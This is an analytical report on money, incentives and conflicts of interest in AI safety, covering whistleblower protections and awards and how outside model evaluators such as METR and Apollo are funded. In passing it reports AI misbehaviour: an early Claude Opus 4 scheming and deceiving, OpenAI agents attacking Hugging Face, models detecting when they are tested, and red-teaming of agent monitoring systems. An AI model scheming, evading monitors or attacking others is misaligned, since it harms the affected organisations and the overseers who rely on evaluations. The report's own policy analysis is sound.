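In August 2025 OpenAI offered a pool of $500,000 for previously unknown flaws in one of its open-weight models, which anyone can download. Judges considered how serious and how new each flaw was. This is better than paying by the number of flaws, but the results depend on the judges' taste, and a sponsor that chooses the judges can favour the kinds of danger it already recognises.

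A prize benefits the donor, who pays only if someone produces something worthwhile. The entrants carry the risk instead, which favours people with savings or a secure job. Low salaries at nonprofits have the same drawback.

### Microsoft's bonus for security

Microsoft links part of its executives' pay to security, as assessed by its board. In 2023 hackers connected to China broke into Microsoft's email systems and read senior US officials' messages. A federal review board blamed Microsoft's security culture. In June 2024 the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine one-third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus.

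Because of the security failures, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year then ending. He received $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have got. His total pay, most of it in shares, still rose to $79.1 million that year and $96.5 million the next. The reduction was about 7% of his pay in the first year.

The board can consider near misses and slow repairs as well as known break-ins, so the scheme avoids the worst faults of a bonus for having no incidents. But the board learns about security partly from the executives whose bonuses it is setting. It also must decide each year's bonus before anyone knows about all the flaws. In July 2025, just after the scheme's first full year, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations.

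An AI company could copy the scheme by linking executives' bonuses to how well they manage the risks of its models. With Nadella's pay package, however, a large rise in the share price would easily outweigh a lost bonus. The scheme would change executives' behaviour more if the board could also reduce their share awards.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could penalise former employees for criticising it in public. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from disparaging it for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity.

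The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. OpenAI's paperwork told departing staff that they had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested equity, and Vox found two cases in which the company gave people only seven days to accept the documents it sent. Other documents let OpenAI exclude former employees from tender offers, which were usually their only chance to sell, so the company could make their shares almost useless without taking them back.

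Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which Kokotajlo said was about 85% of his family's net worth.

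The day after Vox published its first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, although he may not have read that part closely. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, so Kokotajlo kept the shares he had been prepared to lose. The company also released former employees from the ban on criticism unless the ban applied to both sides.

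Altman's statement that nobody had lost equity is a limited defence, because a threat can keep people silent without being carried out. People who had signed also could not publicly explain their silence. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their right to payment for reporting violations.

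In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Jacob Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon's case is different because nobody asked him to stay silent in exchange for his shares. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios reports that more than 115 million people viewed the post. Two current Anthropic employees publicly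 agreed with him, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its shares began to vest after six. He still had equity in OpenAI and has not said publicly how much it is worth. At a Stanford University event, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he had not given it up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, according to NDTV. He agreed that it was "blood money" and that giving it up might make his arguments more credible. He also said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

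He was unsure whether he had been right to leave Anthropic. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out returning to an AI company. He had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it do so later.

### What giving up money proves

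Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. Someone who secretly thought OpenAI was behaving well would have had little reason to risk most of his family's wealth to criticise it. He later kept the shares, but he could not have known that he would when he refused. Coxon's resignation is also evidence of sincerity, since he could have collected his first Anthropic shares by waiting two months. A person may give up money for fame or out of anger at an employer, but these motives seem less likely to explain giving up a fortune than giving up a small sum.

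A researcher's willingness to give up money is much weaker evidence that a warning is true than that the researcher is sincere. A researcher who misunderstands the risks will give up as much money as one who understands them, if both are equally convinced. If 20 researchers see the same test results and one resigns, the other 19 may be biased by their shares, or the one who left may be mistaken. Outsiders have to look at the results to find out which.

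A person's honesty matters more for some claims than for others. Coxon told Axios that AI models often detect when people are testing them. Listeners who can't check this have good reason to care whether he is honest. But his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, and his honesty adds little to the arguments for it.

Coxon's decision to keep his OpenAI shares does not prove that his warnings were insincere. If governments acted on them, the shares would probably lose value, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. He might have gained if his criticism had moved customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Reich was probably right that Coxon would persuade more people if he gave the shares away, because they would have more reason to trust him, although doing so would add no evidence for his forecast.

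### Dismissals and disputed reasons

A company can penalise a critic by dismissing her, without touching her shares, and outsiders often find it hard to establish the reason for a dismissal. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. All three said that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

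OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a more serious breach than the researchers' letter described. It did not publish the details. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered the original reasons weak and noted that OpenAI had held all three dismissal meetings at the same time. He also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that the firings came out of an investigation into leaks.

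OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't disclose, or it may have used a minor breach to remove critics. Either way, its remaining safety staff now know that contact with outside researchers can get them fired, and those with unvested shares have the most to lose. OpenAI could reduce this deterrent without discussing individuals by publishing exactly what employees may share with outside evaluators.

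### Legal protection in late 2026

Most US law protects private-sector whistleblowers only if they report certain kinds of lawbreaking. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further for frontier AI companies. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the act bans retaliation against covered employees who report critical risks and requires an anonymous way to report them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for punishing her.

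The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with such risks, so it may not help a pretraining researcher like Coxon. The danger must also threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and smaller dangers. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

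The bill had not become law by early November 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require large AI developers to protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state laws on AI risk.

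Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal but identify three gaps. The bill would make silencing agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but would not punish companies for writing them. Employees who don't know an agreement is unenforceable may obey it anyway. The SEC already has a rule against such agreements in finance, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. The bill would also leave out unpaid outside testers, and it is unclear whether taking back equity would count as retaliation.

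How a court treats equity could matter more than the double back pay. Suppose a company fires a researcher with a salary of $400,000 and $2 million in unvested shares, and she wins her case after a year. By then she has lost $2.4 million in salary and shares, and double back pay would give her $800,000. If the court decided the shares were too speculative to count and she did not want her old job back, she would still be $1.6 million worse off, not counting any new earnings.

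AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes protecting everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement, which would include many outside testers. It also proposes fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. AIWI is a nonprofit that advises AI company staff on whistleblowing, and its founder, Karl Koch, is one of the writers who identified the three gaps.

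### Whether to pay whistleblowers

Neither Grassley's bill nor California's law pays people for reporting danger, but US financial regulators do pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that AI company employees may be able to use the law behind this programme when their company breaks securities law. An Anthropic employee who proved that the company had lied to investors about a safety test might therefore qualify for an award, while one who reported a dangerous but lawful decision would not.

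Congress has considered awards for people who report one AI-related offence, the illegal export of advanced chips. Congress.wiki's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* describes a bill that would put 10% to 30% of the fines into a fund for awards and running costs. The Congressional Record for 2026 includes a Senate amendment to create a similar programme.

The best case for whistleblower awards in AI comes from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They chose 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. Money influenced the decisions of 27%, even though awards were rarely available. Beri and Baker argue that awards would encourage more people to come forward, and note that the SEC's whistleblower programme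 recovered more than $4 billion in penalties from 2010 to 2023.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample had moral motives. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports had succeeded, so it can't show how many others would have spoken up for money. Payment also may not crowd out moral motives. Beri and Baker cite a study of drug industry whistleblowers who stood to receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered, and whose three main reasons for acting were still integrity, justice and altruism.

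Awards also have drawbacks. A researcher who expects a share of a fine may gain by waiting for a small violation to become a large one. She may also go straight to a regulator when her manager could have fixed the problem in a day, and colleagues may speak less freely if they suspect she is collecting evidence. Regulators can limit these problems by reducing awards for people who delay and increasing them for those who first report internally, as the SEC does. They also need enough staff to separate useful reports from the rest.

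A share of a small fine can't make up for a large personal loss. California's AI law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even if the state gave a whistleblower 30% of that, she would receive $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of losing $2 million if she reports a violation, for an expected loss of $1.2 million. If her report has a 30% chance of leading to a fine, and she would receive 20% of it, the fine has to be at least $20 million for her to break even on average.

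Fines under AIWI's proposal could be much larger. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a 1% fine would be $500 million, and a 10% award from that fine would be $50 million. An award that large would overcome almost anyone's fear of losing her job, but it would also give people a strong reason to exaggerate and give a company's lawyers a way to attack an honest witness. A capped award could cover a whistleblower's likely losses without making her extremely rich.

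Awards work best for clear violations that insiders can document, such as smuggling chips or falsifying a legally required safety report. They work much less well for disagreements about whether a model is too dangerous to release, because there may be no violation and therefore no fine to share. A researcher in that position would benefit more from rules that protect her job and vested equity and let her take her evidence to someone outside the company.

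## Who should pay outside evaluators

An employee's warning carries more weight if an outside evaluator can check it, but evaluators need an income too. If a company chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator can win future work by being lenient.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 each time it tests a company's models, and the company will need twelve tests over the next three years, for a total profit of $2.4 million. If a harsh report lowers the evaluator's chance of keeping the client from 90% to 60%, its expected profit falls by $720,000, even if the report is entirely correct. Other companies may also read the report and hire a more lenient evaluator. The evaluator therefore has a financial reason to soften its reports even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat.

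### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Investors relied on the grades, but the banks chose the agencies, and a bank that expected a poor grade from one could try another. Many securities with the highest grade later lost most of their value.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that connect errors in credit ratings to the rating agencies' business interests. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies seeking ratings. The gap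 between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Reforms mostly left the basic arrangement in place, and issuers still choose which agencies rate them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront, so that a fee would depend less on the grade. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to securities, but Congress settled for a study of the idea.

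### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sends its report to the state regulator.

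Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

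Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They chose 233 factories at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
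3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings that auditors had taken under the old system, to see how honest ordinary audits were. The auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in smoke were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of these readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

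The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at factories that were paying it. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

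Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised it separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks it, and checks have little effect if auditors still win clients by being known as lenient. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors and the people checking them might have learned to collude.

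### How far AI evaluation resembles a pollution audit

Gujarat had certification, rotation and penalties for false reports before the experiment, but auditors still invented readings. A written policy on conflicts of interest may therefore achieve little if an AI evaluator's income depends on pleasing the company it tests.

Random assignment would be harder in AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the Gujarat factories, and many could do the same job. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers. But assignment can be useful without being random. If a public body chose among even four or five qualified evaluators, a company could no longer pick the most lenient one.

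A second evaluator with access to the same version of a model could check some of the work by rerunning a sample of the tests. This would expose careless or invented results, but not a danger that both evaluators' tests missed. In Gujarat, an instrument held at the same chimney gave a good measure of its actual emissions, but nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous a model is. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might only encourage both to run the same familiar tests.

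The largest difference is what happens after an honest report. About 10% of the Gujarat factories had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the study, so factories had reason to take the regulator seriously. An AI evaluator can usually only publish its findings, and sometimes it needs the company's permission to do so. Better payment arrangements might therefore make evaluators more truthful without making the companies any safer.

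### METR's rules about money

METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, which gives it the advantage of central payment without a central fund. It states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Its listed supporters include foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. However, AI companies do give METR access to their models and a "significant" amount of free use, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering.

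METR used to accept donations from AI company employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was loose, since an organisation spending $20 million a year could have received $9 million from people whose wealth depended partly on its findings. Supporters also discussed whether METR should accept the money that Google adds when its employees give to charity.

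METR has since closed this route. Its *Why donate?*, which dates from May 2026 or later, rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", so their employers have no employee donations to match. The wording does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares.

The stricter rule does not seem to have left METR short of money. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, enough to pay about 177 people $400,000 each for a year. But METR has other costs, and the commitments may cover several years.

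METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers more than donations. It commits the organisation to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any remaining conflicts in the relevant assessment. This is more useful than a general statement on a website because readers can consider the conflict when judging a particular finding, though they still have to guess how much it mattered.

One of METR's conflicts of interest comes from its own policy work. It developed an early version of the policies under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many companies have since adopted policies based on the idea. METR may therefore find it awkward to conclude that such policies don't work. Evaluators in any small field will often have helped design the things they assess, and changing who pays them would not remove that conflict.

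### Apollo's case for charging

Apollo Research, a British evaluator that is now a for-profit company, tests whether models deceive their users or pursue goals of their own. It takes the opposite view on fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the company generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry.

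Under its norms, Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It accepts payment for its work from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, but takes no grants or investments from them. It also removes staff from an evaluation if it considers them to have a financial interest in the organisation being tested.

The ban on payment by results stops a company from offering $500,000 for a favourable report and nothing for a critical one, but the company can still pay for a critical report and never hire the evaluator again. The hope of future work was part of the problem in Gujarat, and Apollo's rules do not remove it. The rules would be stronger if Apollo's clients signed multi-year contracts that they could not cancel after a bad result.

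There is some evidence that an evaluator in Apollo's position can be blunt. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing the model, even for use inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice alongside the finished version. Apollo gained attention and credibility from the episode, so its honesty may have helped its business. But one well-known case is weak evidence about the reports that companies do not publish.

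Apollo also has a point about fairness, since Anthropic can easily afford to pay for checks on its products and it is odd for charitable donors to pay instead. Free evaluations could also make it harder for other evaluators to charge enough to do the work properly, and Apollo says it wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. In Gujarat, the price of an audit fell below the cost of taking the measurements, although the cause there was auditors competing to please the factories.

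The weakness of Apollo's policy is therefore the link between the client and the evaluator, not that AI companies pay. A company could pay for an evaluation through a third party that chose the evaluator.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A company can also influence an evaluator by paying for the test itself. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. This benchmark, or standard test, had several hundred very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

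On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. The same day, Epoch published a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Until then, Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI was involved.

The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2025, when a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Some said they might not have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train models on them was only verbal.

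Later that month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to 50 to test OpenAI's models independently, and promised to be more open with contributors in future. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This did not show that OpenAI had cheated, because, as Epoch noted, OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or used a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

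OpenAI could benefit from this arrangement even without asking for a lenient grade. It had seen questions that its competitors had not, and it could announce a result that nobody else could check at the time. Even if OpenAI behaved perfectly, outsiders had to trust its word. The secrecy also kept the mathematicians from choosing whom they worked for.

Holding back some solutions addresses the risk of cheating, and prompt disclosure lets readers judge the remaining risks. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. But a list of donations may not reveal commercial contracts, and the trouble came from a commercial contract. Evaluators should publish both, and should refuse any contract that forbids them to name the client.

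### Dependence without fees

An evaluator that charges nothing still depends on the company for access to its models. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator receives $3 million worth of free model use a year. If publishing a critical report carries a 20% chance of losing that access for two years, the expected loss is $1.2 million, which is more than the paid evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose.

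Companies can also limit what an evaluator sees and says. METR did its early tests for AI companies under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation. It wrote *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* partly because people were treating those tests as audits. METR noted there that its future work as an evaluator would depend partly on whether the companies wanted to work with it and would give it the necessary access.

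In October 2025 METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted version, had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. An outsider cannot tell from a favourable verdict alone whether the evaluator was right, was lenient or did not see enough.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have punished METR for finding problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic gave METR access for further reviews in May, September, October and November. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face and published its findings in August. By October, it was testing OpenAI's monitoring system.

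These cases are reassuring, but they involve companies that had already agreed to scrutiny. Finding a weakness that engineers can repair also harms a company much less than recommending that it halt its main model. There is no public case yet of METR making such a recommendation and keeping its access.

Confidentiality creates a less visible form of dependence. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff must not base comments about AI companies on non-public information. Companies would probably share much less without such rules. But the outsiders who know most about a company's risks are then less free than other outsiders to discuss them, and the public cannot tell whether their silence means they have no concerns.

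Regular reports on the whole industry could reduce a company's power to retaliate. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each participating company periodically and combine the results into a public assessment. The first of these, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, examined the risk of AI agents escaping control while working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Readers would easily notice if a company dropped out of the next report while its competitors stayed in, but they might not notice if it quietly declined a one-off evaluation.

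The prospect of future jobs also puts pressure on evaluators. METR sets salaries to compete with AI companies because it wants to hire the same people, and those companies want to hire evaluators too. An evaluator who may apply to Anthropic next year, and could receive shares there, has a reason to avoid annoying it now. Apollo's rule on financial interests would not obviously cover an application she has not yet made.

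US law addresses a similar problem by generally barring an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Employees of AI evaluators could promise not to join a company for a year after assessing it, in return for a year's pay if they leave. Paying someone who earns $400,000 for that year would be expensive, so the arrangement makes most sense for the few people who sign the final assessment. An evaluator should also require staff to report job negotiations with a company they are assessing, and take them off that work until the negotiations end.

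### Evaluators inside the company

Some people want evaluators to work inside AI companies for long periods instead of arriving shortly before a release. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR has already tried short placements. It spent three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring system, and in October 2026 it described a similar project at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it paid for its employees' time from its own funds.

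A permanent evaluator could see how a company makes decisions as well as what its finished models do. She could notice, for example, that a team had dropped an inconvenient test. But she would also eat lunch with the people she was assessing, and might start to share their concern about meeting deadlines.

Evaluators can be reluctant to confront a company even when it does not pay them, as a case from banking suggests. US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. One former examiner, Carmen Segarra, examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. She said her superiors fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. But she had secretly recorded meetings in which some of her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank.

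An embedded evaluator needs more than an outside salary. Her own organisation should decide when her placement ends and move her to another company every year or two. The company should not be able to remove her without giving a public reason. She also needs a right to report serious concerns to the board and a regulator, since a confidentiality agreement could otherwise stop her from speaking out, just as it could an employee.

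### Independent audits in law

Legislators have often proposed outside audits of AI companies but have given less attention to who would hire the auditor. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. A draft of California's 2025 law protecting some whistleblowers also included an audit requirement, but legislators removed it.

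AB 1405, one of two other Californian bills from 2025 that concerned auditors, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors if someone could detect them. The regulator in Gujarat had the power to exclude auditors, but it had no reliable way to tell which reports were false until the researchers introduced repeat readings.

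SB 813, as first proposed, would have allowed the state's attorney general to approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm. If a certificate saves a developer an expected $100 million in damages, the developer can afford to pay generously for one, which could give certifiers competing for its business a stronger reason to be lenient. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a careless certifier, but perhaps only after an accident had revealed the carelessness.

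The European Union's AI Act has a better structure, at least on paper. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the Commission chooses the experts, they do not need to please the company to be hired again. The Commission can also demand access from the company, which removes much of the company's power to refuse, something neither METR's donors nor Apollo's contracts can do.

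Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but without a regulator to act on the results.

### Company, levy, government or donors

Who pays outside evaluators matters mainly because of the powers that usually come with paying. The table compares four possible sources of funding for frontier model evaluations.

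| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main pressure on the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under assessment | The company | To win repeat business | Apollo's paid evaluations |
| All AI companies, through a levy | A public or independent body | Industry influence over that body | Fees that fund US bank supervision |
| Government | A public agency | Political priorities | The AI Security Institute |
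| Donors | The evaluator, if the company agrees | Donors' views, and the need for access | METR |

A levy would make AI companies bear the cost, as Apollo says they should, while preventing any of them from rewarding a lenient evaluator. If five companies each had yearly revenue of $50 billion and paid 0.1% of it into a common fund, the fund would receive $250 million a year, about three and a half times what METR raised in commitments over six months. An independent body could use the money to assign evaluators, pay them fixed fees and commission repeat tests.

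This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, except that the researchers there raised the money for the central fund themselves and the factories did not pay into it. Funding it with a levy on the companies is untested. A levy that is the same whatever an evaluator reports should not change the evaluator's incentives, but it would give the companies a reason to lobby for a smaller fund or a friendlier body to run it.

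A levy can also fail if companies can choose who collects it. Before 2008, several US agencies supervised banks and relied on those banks' fees for funding. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and critics said it had chosen a gentler supervisor. Congress later abolished the office. All AI companies should therefore pay into the same fund, and a company that dislikes its evaluator should not be able to move to another scheme.

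Direct government funding is simpler, and a government can give its evaluators a legal right of entry. But it exposes them to politics, since a new minister may cut the budget or discourage unwelcome findings. Governments also struggle to match the salaries that METR pays. They can partly avoid this problem by hiring outside evaluators, as the European AI Office has done with METR, though an evaluator that came to depend on one agency's contracts would have an incentive to please that agency.

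Donors can act before a law exists, and METR's record suggests that they can pay for good work. But they cannot compel a company to give evaluators access, and an evaluator that loses its largest donor may have to dismiss staff. Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. An evaluator is safer with several donors whose interests differ than with one, and a reserve covering a year's costs would help it publish something its donors dislike.

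Letting companies pay their evaluators is least worrying for red-teaming, because an evaluator that finds nothing risks embarrassment if a competitor breaks the model's safeguards a week later. If an evaluator is too lenient in judging a model safe enough to release, nobody may notice for years. Public money or a levy should fund those release judgements first, even if companies continue to buy their own red-teaming.

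## Donors, career grants and their conflicts of interest

Besides funding outside evaluators, donors pay people to train for safety work, to move into it from other careers, and to do research without an employer. The donor, the person who recommends a grant and the person who receives it often know one another. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, some of the field's largest prospective donors have been people who work at a frontier AI company.

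### Stipends and career grants

Many newcomers start with a fellowship. MATS, a nonprofit programme based in Berkeley, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about twelve weeks. For early 2026 it advertised a stipend of $15,000, free housing, and $12,000 for computing power. Anthropic advertised a four-month fellowship for 2026 that paid $3,850 a week, or about $66,000 in total, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. Its weekly stipend was about three times that of MATS, but fellows had to find their own housing.

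Anthropic's fellows may also hope for a job at the company, which has said that about 40% of its first group of fellows later joined full-time. Even before she owns any Anthropic shares, a fellow who wants a job there has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company with her research.

Other newcomers apply for grants to retrain or change careers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grant-maker, offers them, as does the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that collects money from many donors. Suppose a physicist who earns $80,000 a year receives $50,000 to spend six months learning to test AI models. The grant is more than the $40,000 she would have earned in that time. But if she then needs four months to find a job, the grant has to last ten months, which leaves her $5,000 a month instead of the roughly $6,700 she earned before.

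Career grants open the field to people without savings, but they make recipients unusually dependent on their funders. An employee who falls out with her manager can look for another employer, whereas an independent researcher may know of only two or three funders who would pay for her work, and those funders probably talk to each other.

### The loss of FTX's money

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed the danger of relying on one donor. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million to some 260 grants and investments, many of them in AI safety. After the collapse, its staff resigned and warned that they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised.

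The people handling FTX's bankruptcy tried to recover gifts that organisations had already received, in order to repay FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to return nearly $27 million.

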